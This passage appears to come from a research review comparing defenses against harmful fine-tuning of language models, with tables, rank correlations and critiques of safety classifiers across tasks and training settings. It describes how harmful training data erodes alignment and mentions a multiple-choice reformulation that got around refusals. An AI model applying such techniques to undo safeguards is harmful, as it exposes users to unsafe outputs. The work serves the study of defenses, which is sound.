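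The short-answer tasks showed little loss from the defense, and a lack of room for improvement doesn't fully explain why. Training raised Llama-1B's accuracy by 49 points on ARC and 29 on Science10k, but SafeLoRA lowered it by 1 point on ARC and 8 on Science10k. Some of the ARC gain must have come from learning the answer format, since the untrained model scored 19.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. SafeLoRA's projection may preserve the small change needed to print a letter but remove changes needed for better scientific reasoning.

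The Qwen results don't fit this account. SafeLoRA raised GSM8K accuracy by 6.3 points on Qwen-4B and 4.8 on Qwen-8B, even though it removes part of what the model learned. Training on GSM8K's short solutions may have weakened a reasoning style that worked better for the Qwen models, and SafeLoRA may have restored some of it. Neither ARC nor BoolQ suggested a gain that large, so the short-answer tasks were poor predictors of gains too.

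The safety results are also mixed. On Science10k, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama-8B was less accurate than ordinary LoRA and had more flagged answers (6.7% against 3.6%). For Qwen-8B on the same task, ordinary LoRA was more accurate and less often flagged than both the most accurate SafeLoRA version and the safest one.

Choosing the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint over the most accurate one could greatly reduce accuracy. For Llama-8B on GSM8K, this choice lowered the share of flagged answers from 3.2% to 2.5%, or about a dozen answers, but accuracy fell from 67.8% to 49.7%. On BoolQ, the same choice lowered Llama-8B's accuracy by only 0.3 points, so a provider that had used BoolQ to pick its checkpoint would have had no warning of the 18-point loss in math.

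Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint from all the settings and passes but don't report the safest ordinary LoRA checkpoint, which favors SafeLoRA in the safety comparison. Ordinary LoRA might also have produced a safer model if they had accepted lower accuracy.

SafeLoRA's biggest apparent safety gain was on Qwen-4B trained on ARC, where the share of flagged answers at the most accurate checkpoint fell from 48.7% to 5.7%, but that 48.7% is also the least credible baseline. On the Llama models, SafeLoRA preserved some of the coherence that training on ARC and BoolQ otherwise destroyed. With SafeLoRA, Llama-8B gave a sensible one-sentence answer to a question about women in senior jobs. If the same happened on Qwen-4B, much of the 43-point improvement came from more coherent answers.

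### Changing the questions or the classifier

Fine-tuning can appear to make a model safer on one benchmark and more harmful on another, even when its answers are coherent. After training on GSM8K math problems, Llama-8B was much less harmful than the original model on the SORRY-Bench prompts but more harmful on a set of 500 prompts from BeaverTails.

Changing the evaluator can also reverse the trend. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-1B on Alpaca, the share of responses that Llama Guard classified as harmful fell between the first and fifth passes, while the compliance rate measured by the SORRY-Bench evaluator rose overall. Both results can be correct, because a model can respond to a dangerous request with harmless advice. The two measures agreed more closely for larger models.

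This probably resolves an apparent conflict with earlier work by the same group at Canada's National Research Council. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that safety stayed poor or got worse with further passes, rather than recovering. They used the SORRY-Bench evaluator, which measures compliance.

To measure how much results vary by chance, Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, Llama-1B trained for four passes over a set of general instructions had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Even the same trained model gave different scores when they repeated the test. They recommend repeated runs for any claim that one defense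 is better than another, even if that means testing fewer models. By that standard, most of the small differences in SafeLoRA's harmful shares are too uncertain to interpret.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that classifiers can also be biased toward particular models. They ran two common classifiers on more than five million answers, and measured attack success rates differed by up to 24% depending on the model. They warn that a defense can change a model's style so much that its answers no longer resemble the classifier's training data. They cite a defense called circuit breakers, for which classifiers wrongly flagged more answers than they did for undefended models, an error that makes a defense look worse than it is.

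Errors can favor a defense too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. A defense that trains a model to apologize might therefore look safer to such a judge even if its answers were otherwise unchanged. Combining several judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

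Beyer and colleagues also acknowledge that automated judges are the only practical way to grade so many answers, and that a small or noisy test can still reveal a large effect. Noise is much less likely to explain Booster's reduction of the harmful score on SST2 from 33.7 to 8.3 than SafeLoRA's changes of two or three points. But a large gap doesn't rule out the one-letter problem, which can produce a 20-point error by itself.

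### Checking the safety score

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity next to every safety score. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in their case GPT-2. For an answer of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

exp( −(1/N) Σ log q(yᵢ | y₁…ᵢ₋₁) )

where q is the probability GPT-2 gives each token after the ones before it. Suppose GPT-2 gives the answer "C" a probability of 1 in 5,000. Its perplexity is then 5,000, whereas an ordinary refusal might have a perplexity of 20. A high average warns that the safety score may be unreliable. But a plain "No." would also have a high perplexity, and it is a perfectly good answer to many harmful requests. Perplexity can therefore show that a model's answers are unusual without showing whether they are bad.

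They also suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the customer's task. A model trained on ARC would get harmful multiple-choice questions, which it can answer meaningfully with a letter. This could reveal dangers that ordinary prompts miss, since a model that looks safe when it answers in prose might still pick the most effective poison from a list. They cite a 2026 study by Yuheng Chen and colleagues, in which turning harmful requests into forced multiple-choice questions systematically got around models' refusals.

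This seems unlikely to work for SST2. A request for bomb-making instructions has no natural version whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and a model that can print only those two words can't give the instructions anyway. Researchers could at least count how many answers to harmful prompts are just a label. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 outputs by hand whenever someone proposes a new defense, which would take a few minutes if the answers are one word long.

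## Whether defenses keep their ranking from one task to the next

Even if safety scores on SST2 are trustworthy, a provider still has to choose a defense for customers who train on other tasks. The scores can guide that choice only if the defenses keep roughly the same ranking from task to task. Comparing rankings across the four usual tasks is an easy way to test this. If the ranking changes between film reviews and grade-school math, there is little reason to expect it to hold for contracts or clinical notes.

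### Harmful scores on the four tasks

In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues ran an undefended baseline and four defenses on all four tasks, using Llama2-7B and 10% harmful data. The table gives the harmful scores, with each method's rank in parentheses (1 is safest).

| Method | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT baseline | 33.7 (5) | 30.7 (5) | 14.8 (4) | 40.7 (4) |
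| Lisa | 23.7 (2) | 16.8 (2) | 5.1 (2) | 14.3 (1) |
| RepNoise | 32.1 (4) | 27.3 (4) | 16.6 (5) | 36.5 (2) |
| Vaccine | 28.3 (3) | 25.2 (3) | 3.7 (1) | 43.4 (5) |
| Booster | 8.3 (1) | 7.1 (1) | 6.4 (3) | 36.7 (3) |

Booster gives the fewest unsafe answers on the two labeling tasks, Vaccine on GSM8K, and Lisa on AlpacaEval. Booster removes three quarters of the baseline's unsafe answers on SST2 but only a tenth on AlpacaEval, where Lisa gives less than half as many unsafe answers as Booster.

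Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on how well two rankings agree. For each method, take the difference d between its two ranks and square it. With m methods and no ties, the correlation is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

For five methods this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/20. It equals 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. SST2 and AGNEWS rank the five methods identically, so every d is zero and r is 1. The squared differences for the other pairs are below. (AGNEWS gives the same results as SST2.)

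| Method | SST2 and GSM8K | SST2 and AlpacaEval | GSM8K and AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT baseline | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lisa | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RepNoise | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Vaccine | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Booster | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Σd² | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| r | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The five methods' ranking on film reviews matches their ranking on news topics exactly, but correlates only moderately with their ranking on math and hardly at all with their ranking on chat. With only five methods, these correlations can't prove much. Of the 120 possible orders, 27 would give a correlation of 0.5 or more with any fixed ranking, so chance alone would produce one that high more than a fifth of the time. Only a correlation of 0.9 or higher would be unusual at the customary 5% level.

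Tiny differences in scores can also change these correlations a lot. On AlpacaEval, RepNoise is ahead of Booster by two answers in a thousand. If the two defenses swapped places, the correlation between SST2 and AlpacaEval would double to 0.6.

Much of the disagreement between SST2 and GSM8K comes from Vaccine's first place on GSM8K, which is questionable. At the same harmful ratio, Nguyen and colleagues report a harmful score of 13.1 for Vaccine on GSM8K, close to their undefended baseline's 15.6 and far above Booster's 2.9. Replacing Vaccine's 3.7 in the Booster paper's table with 13.1 would raise the correlation between SST2 and GSM8K from 0.5 to 0.8.

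Nguyen and colleagues also ran all four tasks at p = 0.2, with their own method, Antibody, in place of RepNoise. The defense rankings in their results agree much better across tasks. The SST2 ranking has a correlation of 1.0 with AGNEWS, 0.8 with GSM8K and 0.7 with AlpacaEval, and GSM8K and AlpacaEval now correlate at 0.8. The −0.3 in the Booster paper was therefore probably a chance result in one table.

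Lisa's large lead on AlpacaEval does recur. Lisa's harmful score was 11.4, compared with 24.2 for Antibody and 36.9 for Booster. Antibody had scored below 1.5 on each of the other three tasks, SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K. A provider that had tested it only on those tasks would have had no indication that about a quarter of a chat model's answers to harmful prompts would be unsafe.

The task itself may not cause this. In both papers, the AlpacaEval models train for 100 passes over 700 examples, while the other models train for 20 passes over 1,000. In the Booster paper that comes to 7,000 updates instead of 2,000. Longer training should favor Lisa, which keeps working until the last step, over the alignment-stage defenses. Lisa might also have won on film reviews if those models had trained for as long. Someone would have to vary the task and the length of training separately to find out.

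### Usefulness on the same tasks

The next table shows the baseline's usefulness score on each task and how many points each defense added or removed.

| Method | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT baseline | 93.12 | 85.90 | 15.20 | 45.67 | 59.97 |
| Lisa | −0.80 | −2.70 | −3.20 | −4.32 | −2.75 |
| RepNoise | −0.12 | −0.40 | +0.90 | −3.84 | −0.86 |
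| Vaccine | +0.57 | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.96 | −0.02 |
| Booster | +0.11 | +1.30 | +1.90 | −0.48 | +0.71 |

If we rank the five methods by usefulness on each task, the SST2 ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with AGNEWS, 0.5 with GSM8K and 0.6 with AlpacaEval. Much of this correlation comes from Lisa, which is last on every task. Without Lisa, the correlation between SST2 and GSM8K is exactly zero. The other four methods are within 0.7 points of each other on SST2, which is less than the standard error of a single score, so their order on that task is close to random.

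Lisa's own losses are more informative, and they grow with each task across the table, from SST2 to AlpacaEval. The SST2 loss could easily be noise, and the AlpacaEval figure is the least certain because that test has only about a hundred prompts. But Nguyen and colleagues found losses in the same order, of 0.2, 0.9, 1.7 and 3.8 points. If the order were random, two papers would agree on it one time in 24. So Lisa probably lowers Llama2-7B's scores less when the model outputs a label than when it writes out an answer.

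The order didn't carry over to Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues report in the Lisa paper that Lisa raised the model's scores by 2.1 points on SST2 and 3.7 on GSM8K but lowered them by 2.3 on AGNEWS and 4.3 on AlpacaEval.

### What averaging hides

The Booster paper averages each column over the four tasks. Booster (14.6) and Lisa (15.0) have almost the same average harmful score, although their results on the separate tasks clearly differ.

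The near-tie depends on how many tasks of each kind the average includes. Suppose a share w of a provider's customers train chat models, and the rest are spread evenly over the other three tasks. The expected harmful score is then 7.3 + 29.4w for Booster and 15.2 − 0.9w for Lisa, and the two are equal at w = 0.26. An average over four tasks sets w to 0.25, just below that point. One more chat task would have put Lisa clearly ahead, and one more labeling task would have put Booster clearly ahead. The choice of tasks therefore determines how much each kind of customer counts in the ranking, and nobody seems to have made that choice deliberately.

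Averaging usefulness across tasks causes a different problem, since gains on one task cancel losses on another. Vaccine's average loss is 0.02 points because small gains on three tasks offset a loss of about one point on AlpacaEval. RepNoise's average loss of 0.9 points comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval, where it lost 3.8 points. The average also gives a point on GSM8K the same weight as a point on SST2, although one point is a far larger share of the baseline's score on GSM8K.

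### The same setting traces different curves

A provider that tunes a defense on one task also needs the trade-off between safety and usefulness to be similar on the next. The Lisa paper has one of the few tables that can test this. On both SST2 and GSM8K, Huang and colleagues varied how Lisa divides each cycle of 1,000 steps between alignment data and customer data.

| Alignment / customer steps | SST2: HS | SST2: accuracy | GSM8K: HS | GSM8K: accuracy |
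| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 / 0 | 33.8 | 3.56 | 33.8 | 4.3 |
| 900 / 100 | 35.3 | 94.61 | 35.5 | 18.7 |
| 700 / 300 | 37.1 | 94.50 | 35.3 | 18.2 |
| 500 / 500 | 37.9 | 94.38 | 35.4 | 17.3 |
| 300 / 700 | 39.6 | 94.72 | 35.5 | 15.3 |
| 100 / 900 | 40.9 | 95.07 | 34.9 | 14.3 |
| 0 / 1,000 | 32.0 | 86.01 | 34.0 | 4.2 |

In the five settings that use both kinds of data, giving the customer more steps mainly affects safety on SST2 and accuracy on GSM8K. On SST2, the harmful score rises by 5.6 points, while accuracy rises only from 94.61% to 95.07%, a difference of about four film reviews. On GSM8K, the harmful score stays flat and accuracy falls from 18.7% to 14.3%.

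Huang and colleagues say that more customer steps raise the harmful score and accuracy on both tasks, but neither rose on GSM8K across these five settings. Each math score is noisy, but accuracy fell with each increase in steps, which would happen by chance only once in 120 tries.

A provider that mainly wanted accuracy on film reviews would choose 100/900, which is Lisa's default and has the best SST2 score in the table. The film-review scores don't show that, for a customer with math data, this setting would lose almost a quarter of the accuracy available at 900/100 with no measurable gain in safety.

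### SafeTuneBed

Comparisons across tasks are scarce partly because researchers choose different datasets. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, found that over 60% of 24 recent defenses used a combination of datasets that no other defense shared. Their toolkit puts datasets, defenses and safety tests behind one interface, so a researcher can run any defense on any task.

Hossain and colleagues include seven training sets: SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K with 5,000 examples each, chat summaries and database queries with 1,000 each, and two collections of general instructions, Alpaca (50,098 examples) and Dolly (14,624). As a demonstration, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with ordinary LoRA, Lisa, Vaccine and SafeLoRA, using data with 0%, 5% or 30% harmful examples.

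The ranking changed most clearly with the amount of harmful data. With no harmful data, Lisa was often the least safe method. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse, reached 39% on some tasks, against 12–25% for ordinary LoRA and Vaccine. At 30% harmful data, Lisa was the safest, with a rate of 18.6% on Alpaca compared with 38.5% for both of the others. Hossain and colleagues discuss most results as ranges over the seven tasks, and those ranges don't show whether the order holds from one task to the next.

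Vaccine's poor results may also not reflect what the method can do, because the experiments set its strength, ρ, to 0.1, a value that had no measurable effect in the Vaccine paper's own test. The attack success rate is also an imperfect measure, because any answer without a stock refusal phrase counts as a successful attack, even a one-word label.

SafeTuneBed's choice of measures matters more for judging usefulness. The reported scores are for MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. MMLU accuracy stayed near 46% for LoRA and Lisa and between 44% and 46% for Vaccine at the highest level of harmful data, and Hossain and colleagues reasonably conclude that none of the defenses harms general ability much. But like RepNoise's MMLU score, these results don't show whether the model can still learn the customer's task, even though the toolkit includes tasks closer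 to paid work than film reviews are.

### Newer comparisons

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without losing old ones. They trained Llama2-7B on SST2, GSM8K and Python programming. Their results include the most convincing case in any of these papers of methods reversing their ranking on usefulness from one task to another.

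EWC and Refresh Learning, a method that replays safety examples and partly unlearns before each update, ranked in opposite orders on film reviews and programming. With no harmful data, EWC lowered accuracy on SST2, the film-review task, from 95.4% to 92.2%, while Refresh lowered it to 87.3%. On programming, EWC cut the share of problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%, while Refresh scored 20.1%. Both gaps between the two methods are at least three standard errors, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain them. EWC also ranked best on GSM8K, where it lost only one point, less than any of the other five methods.

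The safety rankings in Alssum and colleagues' tests with 10% harmful data were steadier. Lisa had the lowest attack success rate on GSM8K (1.8%) and programming (1.2%) but came fourth on SST2 (6.6%). Two of the three methods ahead of it were less than a percentage point better. The other, learning without forgetting, has the same results with and without harmful data in five of six scores, which may be a copying error.

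There is also less harm to prevent when models are trained on film reviews (SST2) than on the other tasks. When Alssum and colleagues trained undefended models on harmless data, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time after SST2, 46.4% after programming and 66.0% after GSM8K. *Multitask-Bench* (2025) similarly found that training on code generation and translation weakened safety more than training on its other tasks. Most defenses will therefore look good on SST2 when the training data is clean.

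The largest comparison is *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026), which tested the baseline and eight defenses on SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K, using three newer models and three random seeds per run. Half of the training data was harmful. One of the defenses is the paper's own, and it corrects an update only when the update would make the model noticeably worse on too many safety examples.

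The defenses rank consistently on safety, but less consistently on usefulness. In Entesari and Fazlyab's tests, the same three defenses (SafeLoRA, AsFT and their own) have the three lowest harmful scores in all nine combinations of model and task. But on Qwen-3.5-4B, SafeLoRA lowered accuracy by about 2 points on SST2 and 50 on GSM8K, from 63.3% to 13.5%, which is below the 17.0% the aligned model scored before any customer training. Entesari and Fazlyab say that the trade-off is visible on GSM8K in a way that it isn't on the classification tasks.

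The table below gives the correlation between the SST2 and GSM8K rankings in each paper that reports both. The rankings include undefended models, and tied methods share a rank.

| Source | Model | Methods | Safety ranking | Usefulness ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues (Booster) | Llama2-7B | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 5 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Huang and colleagues (Lisa) | Mistral-7B | 6 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
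| Alssum and colleagues, 10% harmful | Llama2-7B | 7 | 0.75 | −0.11 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen-3.5-4B | 9 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen-3.5-9B | 9 | 0.80 | −0.74 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Every safety correlation is positive, and most are around 0.8. These correlations are stronger than the Booster paper's table alone suggests, so a defense that is clearly safer on film reviews will probably be safer on math too, at least with training of similar length. The usefulness correlations range from −0.74 to 0.91. On Qwen-3.5-9B, Vaccine was the most accurate method on SST2 and the least accurate on GSM8K, and Booster was the reverse.

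I would not lean on the exact figures for usefulness, though, because some of the accuracies are odd.

Qwen-3.5-4B scored 100% on AGNEWS before any training and 89% after ordinary fine-tuning. The grader accepts any answer that contains the correct label, so a model that names all four topics would probably get full marks. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B started at 18.5%, whereas *GradShield* reports 86% for the same model. Entesari and Fazlyab cut answers off at 256 tokens, which may stop a model before it reaches its final number. Some of the apparent loss in math ability could therefore be a failure to learn short answers. That failure would still matter to a customer who wanted short answers, but it is different from being unable to do the math.

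A single defense's safety ranking can also change from task to task. In *GradShield*, the paper's own defense had the lowest attack success rate on AGNEWS, GSM8K and both the easy and hard versions of ARC. Filtering the training data with OpenAI's moderation tool ranked second on GSM8K, with an attack success rate of 52%, but last on easy ARC, at 98%, slightly worse than no defense. The drop to last place also depended on the measure, because the filter ranked third on easy ARC by the paper's other safety measure, a rating from 1 to 5.

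Changing the model and the training recipe can alter the defenses' ranking more than changing the task does. The Booster paper reports that Booster lowered Qwen2-7B's harmful score from 25.5 to 1.6 on SST2 with 10% harmful data. Entesari and Fazlyab used the same task and harmful ratio but found that Booster raised Qwen-3.5-4B's harmful score from 43.7 to 49.3. They started from a chat model and aligned it for 20 passes with Booster but only 3 for the baseline, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to Booster. Still, a provider that chose Booster based on the 2024 results and used this recipe on the newer model would have ended up with a less safe model than with no defense.

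## Whether results from light training carry over to heavier training

Researchers have tuned most defenses under light training, with little data and small updates, which is enough for a model to learn to label film reviews. A customer with a harder task may need more data, more passes over it or a higher learning rate, each of which moves the model further from the provider's aligned version.

### How gently the papers train

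The table gives the default settings from five papers, two of which propose defenses that act after the customer's training. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) deletes the weights that matter most for harmful answers. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small change to the finished weights, chosen to raise the model's loss on harmful answers as much as possible.

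| Defense paper | Learning rate | LoRA rank | Examples | Passes | Updates | Updates × learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine | 0.00001 | 8 | 1,000 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.04 |
| Lisa | 0.00001 | 8 | 5,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 0.2 |
| Booster | 0.00001 | 32 | 1,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 0.00002 | 32 | 1,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.04 |
| Antidote | 0.0001 | 256 | 5,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 1 |

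(The Antidote row assumes batches of ten, as in the Booster paper.)

All five papers use AdamW, which changes each trainable parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in one update. The last column, the learning rate times the number of updates, is therefore a crude limit on how far training can move any parameter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on GSM8K for five passes at a learning rate of 0.0002, which gives a limit of about 0.47, more than twenty times that of the Booster default. A law firm that trained on 20,000 contract summaries for three passes at the same rate, in batches of 16, would make 3,750 updates, which gives a limit of 0.75.

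The papers also train few weights, whereas a customer who trains the whole model changes all of them. Wang and colleagues count 25 million weights in the added matrices at rank 32, or 0.37% of Llama2-7B. If the matrices were added to the same layers, rank 8 would come to about 0.1% and rank 256 to about 3%.

Huang and colleagues say they chose such a low learning rate for Vaccine because at a higher one, the customer's data damaged safety more and accuracy didn't improve. This makes sense when the model has already learned the task at the lower rate. GSM8K needed more training, so they raised the number of passes from 20 to 50 and used four or five times as many examples. After that heavier training, Vaccine lowered the harmful score by only 3.4 points, compared with 10 points on SST2.

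### More customer data

In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues varied the number of customer examples, n, from 500 to 2,500 while keeping 10% of them harmful.

| Method | HS, n = 500 | HS, n = 2,500 | SST2 accuracy, n = 500 | SST2 accuracy, n = 2,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT baseline | 13.6 | 75.3 | 85.4 | 92.3 |
| Lisa | 10.6 | 51.5 | 87.0 | 92.1 |
| RepNoise | 13.3 | 73.1 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
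| Vaccine | 4.5 | 73.8 | 90.4 | 94.4 |
| Booster | 3.8 | 50.9 | 92.7 | 94.6 |

With 500 training examples, Vaccine is almost as safe as Booster and far safer than Lisa. With 2,500, Vaccine is hardly safer than no defense, and Lisa is as safe as Booster. These changes don't show up in accuracy, which stays above 90% throughout for the Vaccine and Booster models. Their accuracy lead over the baseline does shrink, from 4.9 to 2.1 points for Vaccine and from 7.2 to 2.3 for Booster, probably because more training stops the baseline from refusing harmless prompts.

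The Lisa paper has a similar result with larger training sets. With 1,000 examples, Huang and colleagues measured a harmful score of 34.6 for Vaccine and 44.7 for the baseline. The gap narrowed with each increase in training examples, and with 5,000 Vaccine scored 52.7 and the baseline 51.6. Lisa's harmful score was still 11 points lower than the baseline's. Lisa's loss of accuracy on film reviews also fell steadily, from 3.8 points to 0.1, so a light test would have overstated how much accuracy it lost on this task under heavier training.

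Math gives a less flattering picture of Lisa's accuracy. These are the Booster paper's results on GSM8K, again with 10% harmful data.

| Examples | HS: baseline | HS: Lisa | HS: Booster | Accuracy: baseline | Accuracy: Lisa | Accuracy: Booster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 10.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 12.4 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| 1,000 | 23.2 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.1 | 11.8 | 18.1 |
| 1,500 | 41.6 | 9.1 | 18.1 | 19.0 | 14.4 | 19.0 |
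| 2,000 | 58.6 | 9.8 | 38.5 | 19.3 | 16.1 | 21.3 |

Lisa's harmful score stays near 10 from 1,000 examples onward, while Booster's quadruples. But Lisa needs 2,000 examples to match the accuracy the baseline reaches with 1,000, and its accuracy loss stays between 3 and 5 points at every training set size. The light test therefore predicts Lisa's accuracy loss on math fairly well. It would have misled a provider about safety, because Lisa and Booster look equally safe at 1,000 examples.

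(The baseline's 23.2 conflicts with the 14.8 in the same paper's comparison of four tasks, which has the same stated settings. The baseline and RepNoise figures in that comparison match the appendix's run at p = 0.05 exactly, so its GSM8K column probably used half the stated share of harmful data. The appendix's figures for p = 0.1 remove Vaccine's odd first place on GSM8K, and the correlation between the safety rankings on SST2 and GSM8K rises from 0.5 to 0.9. They also show Vaccine and RepNoise each losing about 2.5 points of accuracy on math, where the four-task comparison had small gains.)

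### Harmful examples or more training

None of these tables isolates the effect of ordinary customer training. With p fixed at 0.1, going from 500 to 2,500 examples also raises the number of harmful examples from 50 to 250, whereas a hospital that doubles its clinical notes doesn't normally double the number of harmful examples. The number of passes is fixed too, so the number of updates rises from 1,000 to 5,000.

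The Booster paper also varied p with n held at 1,000, and some of those runs contain the same number of harmful examples as runs in the other table. Comparing these runs partly separates the two effects. The last five columns show harmful scores on SST2.

| Harmful examples | Film reviews | Updates | Baseline | Lisa | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
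| 50 | 450 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 950 | 2,000 | 21.9 | 14.5 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 150 | 850 | 2,000 | 49.3 | 31.2 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 150 | 1,350 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 33.5 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 200 | 800 | 2,000 | 61.7 | 39.1 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 46.7 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 33.6 |

Adding harmless film reviews made the model less safe in all fifteen comparisons, even though the number of harmful examples stayed the same and the model saw each of them 20 times. Adding harmful examples had a larger effect. The baseline's harmful score rose by 60.4 points between 500 and 2,000 customer examples. About 40 of those points come from raising the number of harmful examples from 50 to 200, measured at 1,000 customer examples, and the other 20 come from the extra reviews and updates. The split is also close to two thirds and one third for each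 defense.

The extra third could come from spreading the same 200 harmful examples over more batches, rather than from the film reviews themselves. At p = 0.2, about 89% of batches of ten contain at least one harmful example, or roughly 1,800 of the 2,000 updates. At p = 0.1 the share falls to 65%, but there are 4,000 updates, so about 2,600 include a harmful example. Because AdamW rescales its steps, a batch with one harmful example may move the weights almost as far as a batch with two.

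Carrying p over to professional data raises a further problem because p is based on the number of examples, not the amount of text. If each harmful answer has 60 words, the 100 harmful answers in the usual SST2 setup contain 6,000 words, while the 900 film labels contain only 900. If the training code averages the loss over all answer words in a batch, as common software does, the model learns mostly from the harmful answers. With 900 clinical notes of 300 words each instead of film labels, the same 100 answers would be about 2% of the text.

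The undefended models in Wang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. All four tasks had 20 passes and 10% harmful data, and the harmful scores fell as the answers got longer, from 55.5 on SST2 to 54.3 on AGNEWS, 45.8 on GSM8K and 23.1 on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval's score was low partly because it had only 700 examples. SST2 may thus be a harsher test of safety than a long-answer professional task with the same p, even though it is an easier test of learning. A provider can't simply correct for this, since it doesn't know p in advance. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* criticizes existing defenses at the fine-tuning stage for being very sensitive to p.

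### Training on harmless data alone

Several papers include runs with no harmful examples, which separate the effect of training length from the effect of harmful data. In the Lisa paper, the baseline's harmful score was 34.6 after training on 5,000 film reviews, against 34.0 for a model that spent the same stage on alignment data alone, so 20,000 updates on harmless reviews had no visible effect. Vaccine scored 26.6 after the same reviews, eight points better than the baseline. It had no advantage after equally long training with 10% harmful data, which suggests that the harmful examples weakened Vaccine, not the length of training.

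Heavier training gives the same result. Huang and colleagues found a baseline harmful score of 52.3 after training on 5,000 harmless reviews at ten times the usual learning rate. Their aligned model already scored about 53 at a learning rate too small for it to learn much, so it was poorly protected from the start and the reviews did not make it worse.

SST2's film reviews are a bad choice for this check, though. In an appendix to the Vaccine paper, the harmful score of a Llama2-7B model with no safety training fell from 72.6 to 34.0 after it trained on harmless SST2 data. Asked how to make counterfeit money, it answered "counterfeit", and the classifier marked the answer harmless. Including 2% harmful data taught it to write sentences again, and the score was 73.4. ARC and BoolQ produced the same one-word distortion, and here it makes a model look safer. The aligned models may not have given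 one-word answers, but a steady harmful score on SST2 can't rule out that they did.

Math is a better check because the model still has to write out its answers. After training on 1,000 harmless GSM8K problems, Wang and colleagues measured 5.2 for the baseline, 4.6 for Booster and 2.3 for Vaccine. But that is light training, and harmless math training under Alssum and colleagues' recipe left an undefended Llama2-7B open to most attacks. More training on harmless data does not always reduce safety, though. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, safety usually fell in the first pass or two and then recovered. Huang and colleagues conclude only that the effect of harmless data depends on the model and the dataset.

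### Learning rate and number of passes

Huang and colleagues argue in the Antidote paper that earlier defenses work only when the customer trains with a small learning rate and few passes over the data, a limitation they call hyper-parameter sensitivity. They think larger updates undo the protection that Vaccine and RepNoise give the model before fine-tuning, and outweigh Lisa's distance penalty.

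They tested this on GSM8K with 5,000 examples, 20% of them harmful. Each cell gives the harmful score, then accuracy.

| Learning rate | No defense | Vaccine | Lisa | Antidote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0000001 | 52.8 / 4.3 | 46.5 / 1.8 | 52.3 / 4.0 | 53.5 / 4.1 |
| 0.000001 | 70.3 / 14.0 | 66.0 / 10.9 | 55.0 / 5.7 | 61.8 / 11.2 |
| 0.00001 | 80.1 / 23.1 | 79.4 / 25.5 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 65.6 / 17.5 |
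| 0.0001 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 65.3 / 16.1 |
| 0.001 | 79.8 / 23.3 | 77.5 / 25.8 | 77.3 / 24.7 | 68.8 / 20.4 |

At a learning rate of 0.00001, which most defense papers use, Lisa is 15.7 points safer than no defense and 9.5 points less accurate. At 0.0001, it is only 4.6 points safer and equally accurate. Because the safety gain and the accuracy loss both shrink at the higher rate, a provider that measured them at different rates would get a combination that Lisa doesn't produce at either one.

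The results support part of the claim that customers need high learning rates. With no defense, accuracy stops rising at 0.00001, which agrees with the Vaccine paper's reason for choosing that rate, but the Lisa model needs a higher one. A provider that capped the rate at 0.000001 to preserve safety would hurt customers with math tasks, since even the undefended model then gets 14.0% instead of 23.1%. Customers classifying film reviews would probably notice much less of a difference. In the same paper, an undefended model trained on just 100 examples, 20 of them harmful, reached 92.2% on SST2.

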